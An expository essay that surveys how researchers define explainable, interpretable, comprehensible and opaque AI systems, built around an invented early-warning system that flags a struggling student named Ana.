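# What it means for an AI system to be explainable: opacity, interpretability and comprehensibility

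## What do people mean when they call an AI system explainable?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that aims to help people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Researchers, companies and regulators all describe systems as "explainable", but they use the word for several properties. It can mean that a person can inspect the system and follow how it works. It can also mean that the system comes with a readable account of its output, even if nobody outside the developer can see how the system produced that output. In a third usage, a system is explainable if people learn something from it that they can use. A system may have one of these properties and lack the others.

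Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 contributions to the field and dated the surge of interest to 2017. They began with a definition from David Gunning, who ran a US defence research programme on the subject. He defined explainable AI as a set of techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The reviewers thought this was incomplete because people also want explanations for other purposes, such as checking a system for unfairness. Under their own definition, a system is explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to that audience. Anyone who calls a system explainable must therefore say to whom, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a student.

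### Models, features and training

The central part of most of these systems is a model, a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an output such as a number or a category. Each fact is an input feature. The model's parameters are the numbers that set how much each feature counts.

A developer can choose a model's parameters by hand. In machine learning, a computer sets them by training on past cases with known outcomes, adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then predicts outcomes for new cases. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, a model trained on hourly rainfall records for a beach estimates how much rain a beachgoer should expect in a given hour.

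A neural network is a model made of many small calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple curve or cut-off, and passes the answer to the next layer. Each step is simple, but a large network is hard to understand because it has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody labels the ones in the middle layers.

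Consider a much smaller, invented system that warns teachers about students who may fail a course. It computes a score for each student:

score = 3 × missed assignments + 2 × failed quizzes − 1 × forum posts

The system flags any student who scores 10 points or more. Ana has missed three assignments, failed two quizzes and written one forum post. Her score is 9 + 4 − 1 = 12, so the system flags her. With three more forum posts, she would have scored 9 and avoided the flag. The model has three input features and four parameters (the three weights and the threshold of 10), and a teacher could check the whole calculation by hand.

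Real institutions use similar early-warning systems, usually with more data and more complex calculations. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that predicts who will fail a final physics exam. The developers test it on 1,000 students, and it is right about 930 of them. Despite this 93% accuracy, it warned about only 30 of the 50 students who failed, and it also warned about 50 students who passed.

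Figures like these are useful because they show a teacher how often the system errs, but they don't show why it flagged Ana. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when the goal a developer can write down for training doesn't match the real consequences of using the system. Kieser and colleagues' developers trained for accuracy, which counts an unneeded warning and an overlooked failing student as equal mistakes. Most teachers would disagree, so they want to see the reasons behind a flag as well as the error rate.

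### Four kinds of system

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) proposes sorting systems by what the user can see. It responds to Lipton's complaint that machine-learning papers used "interpretability" without an agreed meaning.

In an opaque system, the mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs are invisible to the user. The authors compare such a system to an oracle, which makes predictions without indicating how or why. Their main example is commercial: an organisation licenses an AI product, and the seller does not want to reveal how it works. A system also belongs here if users can look at the code and still gain no insight into its reasoning. Suppose a company sells Ana's college the warning system and the teacher sees only a red mark beside her name. The arithmetic behind the mark is trivial, but for this teacher the system is opaque. (Secrecy is one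 source of opacity; lack of training and sheer size are others.)

A system is interpretable if the user can see, study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. This requires a transparent model and a user with enough technical knowledge to follow it. Doran and colleagues mention regression models, where a person can compare the weights to see how much each feature matters, and linear classifiers, which divide cases by a boundary. Decision trees are another example. They think most users are unlikely to understand a deep neural network in this way. Ana's warning system becomes interpretable once the company prints the formula. The teacher can then see that one missed assignment adds as many points as three forum posts take away, and that Ana is two points over the line.

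Comprehensible systems emit symbols along with their output, usually words but sometimes pictures, that let the user relate properties of the input to the result. The article illustrates this with a photograph and a set of words for objects in it. A user who recognizes that these objects are often found together in a factory will understand why the system labelled the scene a factory. The user must make that connection alone, using background knowledge that the system does not supply. The article therefore treats comprehensibility as a matter of degree, with a system being more comprehensible when its symbols are easier to put together.

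Now suppose the company replaces the formula with a neural network trained on ten years of course records. The teacher cannot follow how the network works, but the screen shows the words "missed assignments, failed quizzes" beside the flag. The teacher connects these with Ana's record and with other students who have fallen behind, and the flag makes sense. The system is comprehensible, although it is still a black box. In this scheme, interpretation requires openness about the mechanism but comprehension does not. A system can have either property without the other, and both are improvements on an opaque system.

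The paper illustrates the difference with a doctor. Most patients regard a doctor as a kind of black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. The doctor explains the diagnosis by pointing to a few high-level indicators from the tests and leaves out how the tests work, so to the patient the doctor resembles a comprehensible system. With colleagues, the same doctor can outline the technical reasoning from symptoms and results to the diagnosis, and they can check each step, so to them the doctor resembles an interpretable system. Which account is better depends on what the listener knows and wants. The paper adds that a doctor may reasonably simplify, or spare a patient worrying details that have no bearing on treatment, and it does not require an explanation to be complete.

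Their fourth category, the "truly explainable" system, responds to a criticism of interpretable and comprehensible systems. These "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves", because a person still has to finish the reasoning. People with different background knowledge may reach different conclusions from the same display. One teacher might read "missed assignments" and decide Ana is not trying, while another might suspect she has taken an evening job.

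The proposed remedy is a reasoning engine. It would combine the symbols that a comprehensible system emits with a knowledge base, a store of facts about how concepts in the field relate, and deduce from them a line of argument that leads to the decision. In Ana's case, the knowledge base might record that the third and fourth assignments give practice in the second quiz's material. The engine could then produce the explanation that Ana skipped the practice, failed the quiz that depended on it, and faces a final exam on the same material.

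As of 2017, the proposal was a diagram and a research direction, not a working system. The paper also leaves one difficulty unaddressed. The engine reasons from the symbols and the knowledge base, and has no access to the network itself. If the symbols have little to do with what determined the network's output, the engine will produce an orderly argument for a decision the network reached in some other way.

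### What word counts can show

Before proposing the categories, Doran and colleagues looked at how four research communities used the relevant words. They collected conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in computational linguistics (ACL), neural networks and machine learning (NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). They searched these for the strings "explain" or "explanation", "interpret", and "compreh", and adjusted the counts to compare years and conferences. Then they identified the words that appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match. The abstract refers to paper titles, but the method described in the body would make little sense for titles.

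Cognitive science used explanation words far more than the other communities did, and the authors suggest this is because cognitive scientists set out to explain the mind. In the neural-network papers, they saw some emphasis in 2008 and a slight rise in 2016. Explanation words appeared near "participant", "task" and "effect" in cognitive science; near "features", "examples" and "words" in computational linguistics; and near terms for methods, algorithms and results in the neural-network papers. The authors read these differences as a sign that some researchers want to probe a system's mechanism and others want to relate an output to a particular input. Interpretable and comprehensible systems correspond to these two aims.

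The counts support a modest claim, that these communities used different words alongside terms for explanation. They cannot show what any author meant. A search for "compreh" also finds "comprehensive experiments" and "reading comprehension", and a search for "explain" also finds sentences about explaining notation. A count of neighbouring words also cannot show whether a paper defined its terms. The four categories are a reasonable proposal prompted by the counts, but they are best judged by their usefulness because the data do not favour them over other possible categories.

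More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it proposed a new method. While 77% of the papers proposed a new method, only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. To check the language model, the researchers answered just 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88% of them. An error rate of that size would not turn 11% into a majority. Lipton complained about the missing definitions ten years earlier, and most papers in this part of the field still lack them.

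### Lipton's division, and where the two schemes cross

Lipton uses "interpretability" as the broad term and divides it into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. A person may understand the whole model, its separate parts, or the method used to train it. Post-hoc explanation gives users other information from the model and need not reveal the mechanism. Examples include a written justification, a set of similar past cases, and a saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that would most change the output if altered. Another is t-SNE, a method that draws complex data as points on a flat map so that similar items tend to lie close together.

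The two schemes overlap a good deal. We can show where by asking only whether the user can see how a system works and whether its output comes with anything readable.

| | Output only | Words or images come with the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Workings hidden** | Doran and colleagues: opaque. Lipton: neither transparent nor explained. *The red mark beside Ana's name* | Doran and colleagues: comprehensible. Lipton: post-hoc explanation. *A network's flag with "missed assignments" beside it; a t-SNE map* |
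| **Workings open** | Doran and colleagues: interpretable. Lipton: transparent. *The printed formula* | Doran and colleagues: interpretable and comprehensible. Lipton: transparent, with post-hoc explanation. *The printed formula with a chart of Ana's points* |

The bottom right cell is useful because a user who can see the formula may still need a chart. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give the example of a regression model, which can be fully transparent and still need a visual explanation when the audience has no statistical training. They also judged that the three-way classification of opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems fits inside the division between transparent models and post-hoc explanation, and they adopted that division because it is more specific. They classed methods that generate symbols as post-hoc text explanations.

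Translating "comprehensible" as "post-hoc" loses a distinction, because "comprehensible" describes what a user receives and "post-hoc" describes how somebody made it. If a developer designed a system from the start to emit words with every output, "post-hoc" would be a poor name for it. Lipton uses the term more loosely than the name suggests, since one of the examples is a recommender system whose developers trained the rating model and the explanatory text model together. Lipton's scheme also has no separate category for the truly explainable system. Its output would look like a post-hoc text explanation, and the scheme does not distinguish between final reasoning done by a machine and final reasoning done by a person.

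Lipton's account also classifies the doctor differently. For Lipton, people can offer only post-hoc explanations, since the process they use to decide may be separate from the one they use to explain. A doctor who sketches a technical argument for colleagues is therefore no more transparent than one who reassures a patient. The colleagues can check whether the argument is sound, but not whether it is how the doctor arrived at the diagnosis. Doran and colleagues treat checking the argument's soundness as enough for their analogy, which is generous, because they define an interpretable system as one that lets people see the actual mapping from input to output.

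Lipton warns that the division between transparency and post-hoc methods is not absolute, and current research supports this. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. It fits Lipton's category of transparency because researchers use it to find out how the model works. But Moshkovitz and colleagues list it among post-hoc methods, because researchers apply it to a finished model that nobody designed to be readable. Both classifications make sense, since one is based on the aim of the work and the other on the state of the model.

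### Is the comprehensible system a category worth having?

Some researchers accept the description of comprehensible systems but doubt that anyone needs the category. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) argue this in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, a survey written for medical AI. They call a system explainable if its model is interpretable by itself, or if a model that isn't comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An explanation is interpretable if it is unambiguous and compact. Its fidelity, which other authors call faithfulness, is how accurately it describes the model. An explanation with full fidelity contains enough information to compute the output, and everything in it is true of the model.

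Given these terms, the authors see no practical need to separate interpretable from comprehensible systems. Hidden workings limit how accurately an explanation can describe the model, but a measure of fidelity already captures that limit. In Ana's case, the printed formula has perfect fidelity because it is the model. The words "missed assignments, failed quizzes" are not enough to compute the network's output, and they may not even be correct about it. The authors argue that a buyer who knows how both explanations score on fidelity gains nothing from the two extra labels.

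This position is sensible for anyone whose main worry is a misleading explanation, but it has two weaknesses. Measuring fidelity means comparing the explanation with the model, and the people who most need the answer often lack the access to do it. The teacher can tell straight away whether the screen shows a formula or a few words, but not how faithful the words are. The objection also assumes that the symbols are meant to describe the model. In the factory photograph, the words name objects in the picture, and the definition doesn't require them to describe what the network used. One counterargument is that a teacher who sees words beside a flag will almost certainly take them for the reasons behind it, so their fidelity matters a great deal.

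Besold and Uckelman gave a fuller defence of the category two years before the survey, so it is not a direct reply. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), they restate the categories, which Besold had helped introduce, and suggest that a comprehensible system may be a "communicating black box". Its inner workings may stay hidden as long as it gives the user symbolic output to use in further reasoning and action.

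Besold and Uckelman support this with an argument from philosophy. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and leaves the person better able to act. It does not have to be strictly true, but it must at least approximate the truth. Many philosophers instead treat explanation as a relation between facts that either holds or does not, whoever is asking, an account Besold and Uckelman think is of little use in practice. Their example is a car that is red because it reflects light of a certain wavelength, because somebody painted it red, or because red is the owner's favourite colour. All of these reasons may be true, but the first suits a physics lesson and does not help police who were looking for a blue car and have found a red one.

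The argument has some force in Ana's case. "Her score is 12 and the threshold is 10" is an accurate, unambiguous and compact account of the formula, so it meets every criterion in the health-care survey's definition. But a tutor who wants to know how to help Ana learns almost nothing from it. "She has three assignments missing" is less complete, but it gives the tutor something to do. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation's usefulness depends on the user and the reason for asking, but they leave relevance out of their definition.

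The defence is weakest on the question of truth. Besold and Uckelman conclude that an explanation should communicate effectively, be sufficiently accurate, be sufficiently truthful, and leave the user with the sense that the search for an answer is over. They consider it important to ask how much truth is sufficient, but set the question aside. They do reject Zeus throwing a thunderbolt as a good explanation of thunder because it falls too far short of the truth, although it may once have satisfied people and guided their actions. Other people could eventually find out that this explanation was wrong, but the user of a communicating black box may have no means of finding out. The last requirement makes matters worse, because a wrong explanation can end a search just as well as a right one. Lipton had already cautioned that developers who tune explanations to please their users may end up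 with plausible but misleading ones.

The category is therefore useful for describing what a user receives, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A college that buys a comprehensible warning system still has to ask for evidence that the words on the screen match what the network did.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) object for a different reason in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*. They report the earlier categories accurately but dispute that interpretation and comprehension are separate, because they think nobody can comprehend a system without first interpreting it. They propose a sequence instead, in which a system becomes interpretable when it discloses information about itself and understandable when it also clarifies that information. Their setting is a rescue robot working with a human partner. The robot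 discloses its plan by announcing that the team should search the kitchen, and clarifies the plan by adding that its sensors show two trapped people there. The sequence works well for a robot that can state its goals and plans. It fits the neural network in Ana's college less well, because the words beside the flag may help a teacher who knows nothing about how the network operates.

### A vocabulary that has not settled

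Interviews suggest that these disagreements persist among people who work with explanation methods. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who apply these methods to language-processing systems. Seven said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. When asked for definitions, ten linked explainability to accounts of a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten linked interpretability to understanding the model's internals. The researchers varied more in their use of the terms than the practitioners did. Fifteen people are too few to represent a profession, and the interviewers had approached 94 to find them.

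Official guidance does not help much, because NIST's definitions are roughly the reverse of what most of the interviewees said. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework for managing AI risk that the agency is now revising, uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it made a decision, and "interpretability" for the meaning of the output, or "why". If Ana's college asked for an "interpretable" system, a supplier following NIST might describe why the system flagged each student, while one who shared the interviewees' usage would hand over the model.

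Researchers also disagree about how interpretability and explainability depend on each other. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found three incompatible positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that explainable models are always interpretable, but that some interpretable models give no valid explanation. A third group treats the words as synonyms. Zhong then proposes new definitions of both terms, in which interpreting is something an observer does and explaining is something one party does for another. The distinction is clear, but it adds to the number of definitions already in use. Verhagen and colleagues also found overlapping definitions when they tabulated how others had defined explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability. For each of the four terms, at least one author had defined it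 as how well people can understand the system.

This kind of confusion leads to errors when one publication summarises another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Hussain, Hussain and Hossain, 2021) cites the 2017 article and describes its opaque and interpretable systems correctly, but says that users of comprehensible systems know both the mapping from inputs to outputs and the specific rules behind it. In the 2017 article, a system can be comprehensible even if its users know neither. A reader who relied on the survey would think comprehensible systems were the most open kind, when such a system may be opaque and merely provide a few words with its output.

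The wording hints at how the mistake came about. The original paper refers only to symbols, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' one-sentence summary refers to "symbols or rules" that a model outputs along with its "specific output". Hussain and colleagues, who also cite that review, write "symbols (rules)" and use the same phrase about specific output. They may have worked from the summary, in which case its small addition of "or rules" led to the reversal of meaning in their survey.

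Lipton's article has had similar treatment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that researchers use interpretability, explainability and transparency inconsistently. It gives good reasons for concern, including that clinical and regulatory reviewers need to know what a claim about a model means. It then credits Lipton with distinguishing interpretability from explainability, but Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation and places both under interpretability.

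Kieser and colleagues, whose physics example appeared earlier, made nearly the same mistake and have since corrected it. Their chapter notes that writers use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, and that Lipton had warned of the misunderstandings this causes. It then attributes to Lipton a scheme with explainability at the top and transparency and interpretability beneath it. Two footnotes added after publication correct the chapter. The first concerns a definition of explainability taken from the researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who had offered it as a definition of interpretability. The second states that interpretability is Lipton's overarching term and that the chapter uses it in a narrower sense, mainly for post-hoc explanations. It also corrects the phrase "ad-hoc interpretations" to "post-hoc interpretations". Kieser and colleagues call both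 discrepancies oversights. Their chapter is a guide for people who bring AI into schools, and a teacher who read the uncorrected version and then turned to Lipton's article would have found "interpretability" used for the whole scheme rather than for one part of it.

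## What makes a system opaque, and to whom?

A system can be opaque to one person and not to another, depending on what each of them knows. The supplier's engineer can follow the sum behind the red mark beside Ana's name, but the teacher cannot. This difference is hard to explain if opacity is built into the machine, which Facchini and Termine call the "received view" and say most explainable-AI researchers hold without stating it. On that view, a neural network is opaque because it is internally complex and does not work with symbols that people can read.

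### Opaque to someone, at some time

The usual starting point is a definition of opacity for computer simulations, from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The definition mentions a person because two people can know different things about the same process, and a time because people learn and forget. If the company prints its formula on Tuesday, the warning system is opaque to Ana's teacher on Monday but not on Wednesday, although nobody has changed the system.

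The definition has no rule for deciding which details are "relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader may regard as part of the justification and another as too trivial to include. For Ana's teacher, the weights and the threshold are relevant and the programming language probably isn't. Counting every detail as relevant would make almost everything a computer does opaque to almost everybody, while counting only a few would let a supplier say that whatever it keeps hidden is irrelevant.

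Humphreys also defines a stronger condition, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He thought this was true of most computer simulations, because they are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand the computation. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant, since even a simple sum happens too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, because a person who checked one operation per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to check a billion of them. Creel adds that someone who checked every step might still not understand how the steps together produce the result.

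### Secrecy, lack of training and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three causes of opacity, each with its own remedy, in systems such as credit scoring, spam filters and search engines. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or the mathematics of machine learning, which can involve thousands of quantities at once, may not match the way humans reason.

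The company keeps its formula secret from Ana's teacher, and could end that secrecy by publishing the formula. It could also show the formula to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but that would make the system transparent only to the auditor. The teacher would have to trust the auditor's report.

Lack of training becomes a problem once the formula is public. A teacher who is uncomfortable with algebra may learn nothing from it, though a worked example with Ana's numbers would probably be enough to explain it. If the company published its program code instead, the teacher would need a programming course or a colleague who could read it.

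Neither remedy helps much if the supplier uses a neural network with ten million parameters. Even if the supplier published all of them and the teacher took a degree in computer science, the teacher still couldn't say why the network flagged Ana. Someone would have to replace the network with a smaller model, find a way to analyse the original, or summarise what it does, and shorter summaries tend to be less faithful. A college that wins disclosure may therefore find that the system is still opaque, because of its size rather than the supplier's secrecy.

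### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Creel concentrates on systems that are opaque even to skilled people with full access, rather than on opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to record. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second and keeps about 100. The change was described as "a nightmare", and some of the physicists objected to it because nobody could reconstruct why the method discarded the rest.

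Creel divides transparency into three forms, and a person can have any of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have added many local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in climate theory. In the warning system, the printed formula provides functional transparency.

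Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists discovered its importance when two standard software packages gave different answers to the same calculation, which led them to coding errors that their field had not noticed. Suppose the supplier's code counts assignments as missed until a teacher grades them. The printed formula wouldn't show this. To find the mistake, someone would have to read the code or enter an invented student with one ungraded assignment and check the score.

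Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. A college is more likely to have trouble with its records. If Ana had written four forum posts but the data transfer from the forum had failed after the first, the system would still give her 12 points and flag her, when her correct score was 9. A teacher who knew the formula and an expert who had approved every line of code could both miss the error. They would need a log of the numbers that went into the calculation that night.

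A neural network can be transparent in one of these ways and opaque in another. An engineer can know exactly how the training procedure works and, at least for a smaller network, trace a case through every unit. The engineer may still be unable to say what overall rule the network has learned or how much each unit contributes to its success. Creel therefore says such a network lacks functional transparency.

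*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart 2026) reaches a similar result by treating opacity like a disease. The symptoms are the difficulties scientists report with machine learning, such as trouble predicting what a model will do, and Humphreys's definition is a possible diagnosis. Beisbart finds that the diagnosis applies to some forms of machine learning but explains only part of the trouble. Another cause is that researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. A defender of Humphreys could call such a description a "relevant element", but this stretches the term, because a description of the whole process is not one of its steps.

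Beisbart sees two ways to define "opacity". It could cover all the difficulties, or it could refer to one cause that explains many of them. The broad use suits a teacher who has noticed a difficulty but doesn't yet know its source. A college that wants the supplier to fix the problem has to be more specific, since a data log won't help if the problem is that the formula is secret.

### Which properties make a neural network opaque?

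Writers have blamed several properties of neural networks for their opacity, often without asking whether each one could cause it. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, examined five of these properties.

He first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to a certain output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced the parameters. Doctors justify diagnoses in two corresponding ways. They may point to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. In Ana's case, explaining the inference means saying why her record led to a flag, and explaining the training means saying how the records of past students led the model to give a missed assignment 3 points.

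Søgaard looks for the cause of opacity by taking a small model that is already transparent, adding one property, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse method, removing a property from a network and checking whether it becomes readable, because opacity may have several causes and removing one of them might not be enough. He uses two kinds of transparent model, decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a nested set of if-then rules. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature is in each category and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent.

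| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It works with values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output does not always change in proportion to its input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Some of its parameters have no defined meaning | No | No |
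| Incrementality | Training adjusts the parameters one batch of examples at a time | No | Yes, if the order of the examples affects the result |

Size makes even simple models inference-opaque. A naive Bayes classifier might judge a short film review favourable because it contains four positive words and two negative ones. In longer reviews, the lists of positive and negative words become too long for anyone to keep in mind. A decision tree with thousands of nested rules is also too large to keep in mind. But size does not make the training opaque, because each parameter is still a simple statistic. Anyone with the records could work out what share of failing students had missed three assignments, however many other figures the model contained.

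Continuity and nonlinearity don't explain opacity, because transparent models have them too. Naive Bayes uses probabilities, which are continuous, and decision trees are nonlinear. Ana's warning system is also nonlinear, since going from 8 points to 9 changes nothing but going from 9 to 10 triggers a flag, and any teacher could easily understand it. Søgaard also combines two simple nonlinear functions and shows that a reader can work out the result by hand. An input x stays the same up to 15, becomes 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and becomes 12x + 19 above 30.

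His case against instrumentality is less convincing. Søgaard compares the unlabelled quantities in a network's middle layers with mass, which is the product of volume and density. He argues that a small decision tree would remain readable if one of its rules used such a compound quantity. But mass has a name and a role in physics. A unit in the warning network might compute 0.7 × missed assignments − 1.3 × forum posts, and a teacher could do the arithmetic without knowing what the result measured. It is debatable whether this teacher could say *why* the network flagged Ana, and Søgaard's definition does not specify what counts as saying why.

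The argument about incrementality is stronger. A neural network usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them after each small batch of examples. Every adjustment depends on the network's current state, so the same examples in a different order can lead to different parameters. Even a network with only two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples have changed them in an order that nobody recorded. If the supplier had set its weights this way, the teacher could check Ana's score in seconds and never find out why a missed assignment counts for 3 points and not 2.5. (Some incremental methods avoid the problem. One of them, ID5R, always produces the same decision tree from the same examples.)

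Training history makes no difference to inference-opacity. A network's random starting parameters could, by extraordinary coincidence, be identical to those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to read, even though one had not been trained on any data.

If Søgaard is right, engineers have to make large networks much smaller to make them transparent. Replacing continuous values with discrete ones, or nonlinear functions with linear ones, would not be enough. Some pruning methods can remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but this still leaves 50,000 parameters in a network that started with a million.

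### Is size the whole explanation?

Deep networks usually have all five properties, and the combination might cause opacity even if most of the properties would not cause it alone. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one of them, since some have only two-valued parameters and others have no nonlinear functions. He also mentions online random forests, which are collections of decision trees updated as new data arrive. They are instrumental and incremental, yet small ones are easy to read. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque and proposes, as a "bold" hypothesis, that none exist. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only cause.

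The replies do not fully answer the objection, because a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect whether properties make each other worse. Suppose the warning formula had a thousand terms. It would be too long to take in, but the teacher would still know that another missed assignment adds 3 points for every student. In a nonlinear network of the same size, the effect of a missed assignment could depend on the other 999 inputs. Both models may be inference-opaque, but the teacher would have no such rule for the network that holds for every student.

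Small programs that run for a long time are another difficulty for Søgaard. Humphreys discusses agent-based simulations, in which many units follow set rules. The rules may be short, but people can discover the resulting patterns only by running the program. Søgaard could reply that a long run is a kind of size, but he defines size as the number of parameters.

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it part by part. By these definitions, the original warning formula is fathomable, the thousand-term version is only intelligible, and a large neural network is neither.

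Søgaard objects that Zerilli ties intelligibility to linearity. A rule that outputs "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear, yet anyone can understand it. He also points out that neural networks can be translated into decision trees, which suggests that the two differ mainly in size. The confidence rule shows that a model need not be linear to be intelligible. But Zerilli's more useful claim is that linear models remain intelligible as they grow, and the thousand-term formula supports it.

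The philosopher Florian Boge thinks deep networks are opaque in a way that other scientific models are not. He separates the question of *how* a network learns from *what* it has learned, and argues that researchers can investigate either one alone. His evidence includes an experiment in which physicists trained a network to recognise signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated data. They then removed information about particular physical quantities and measured how much worse the network performed. In one version, it could still pick out some of the signals after they removed the particle's mass, but it did no better than chance when they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the particle tracks. The physicists learned what the network had relied on without studying how its parameters had changed during training.

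Boge sees no counterpart to this problem in computer simulations, because their designers start with ideas about what they are modeling and write those ideas into the program. Søgaard answers that deep networks are not opaque in any unique way, since other learning methods share the properties that matter. If Ana's college trained a neural network on its website's raw activity logs, the network might pick up a pattern of logins after midnight that happens to identify students with evening jobs, although nobody had defined such a feature. A large random forest could pick up the same pattern. Boge's contrast therefore holds between models that people design and models learned from data, but it does not set deep networks apart from other learned models.

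### Are people any less opaque?

If the college gave up its warning system, a teacher would have to decide which students need help, and teachers are not transparent either. Søgaard illustrates this with a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, a new patient with bushy eyebrows and trouble breathing at night, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced the decision. Mary may be unable to confirm or deny this because she is unaware of the association. She may also have forgotten the patients from whom she learned it. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog, makes the more general point that many processes in our brains are hidden from us even when we can observe their inputs and outputs.

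Søgaard concludes that neural networks are in practice less opaque than people. An engineer could print out every calculation in a network, but nobody can do this for Mary's brain. A developer can also keep a complete record of a network's training, whereas nobody has one of Mary's education and career.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his definition, which depends on whether experts can say why an input leads to an output. A printout of a billion calculations doesn't let them do that. A network's real advantage is that people can experiment on it. The supplier can rerun Ana's record with one fewer missed assignment, then with one fewer failed quiz, keeping everything else the same. A teacher who reconsidered Ana's case would remember the first decision and might try to be consistent with it.

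Only people with access to the network have that advantage. Ana's teacher may not have access, but can ask a colleague for reasons, dispute them, and notice if they change from one student to the next. Søgaard accepts that people may be preferable on other grounds, including their legal status and, in some settings, the dignity of the person they are dealing with.

### When does opacity matter?

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists who use a model to understand something in the world need more transparency when a mistake could do more harm. When the stakes are high, they need stronger evidence from outside the model that the patterns it uses are real, and stronger evidence that it uses the patterns they think it does.

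Sullivan compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Doctors already judge moles by their appearance, so good independent evidence supports the patterns it uses, although biased training data made it accurate only on white skin. The other supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers hoped it would support a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. The link between facial structure and orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar ideas to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan therefore sets a much higher standard for this network. It did poorly when the researchers checked which parts of the images mattered most, because they found that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle. By contrast, a network that reads handwritten digits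 needs far less scrutiny.

Sullivan's *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022) describes a case in which opacity could have led to patients' deaths. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. A more readable model, trained on the same data, showed that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not deploy it.

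A warning system could make a similar mistake. If a college has always assigned a personal tutor to students who miss five assignments, its records may show that most of those students pass. A model trained on the records could treat five missed assignments as a sign that a student will pass, and a college that trusted it might take the tutors away. If the model were printed as a formula, a teacher would spot the problem at once.

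Some philosophers think we can rely on a model even if it is opaque. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) describe computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop. It holds that a person is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from tests, the model's past record and expert knowledge. Most people use a calculator on this basis, and the position is a sensible reply to the demand that everything be fully transparent.

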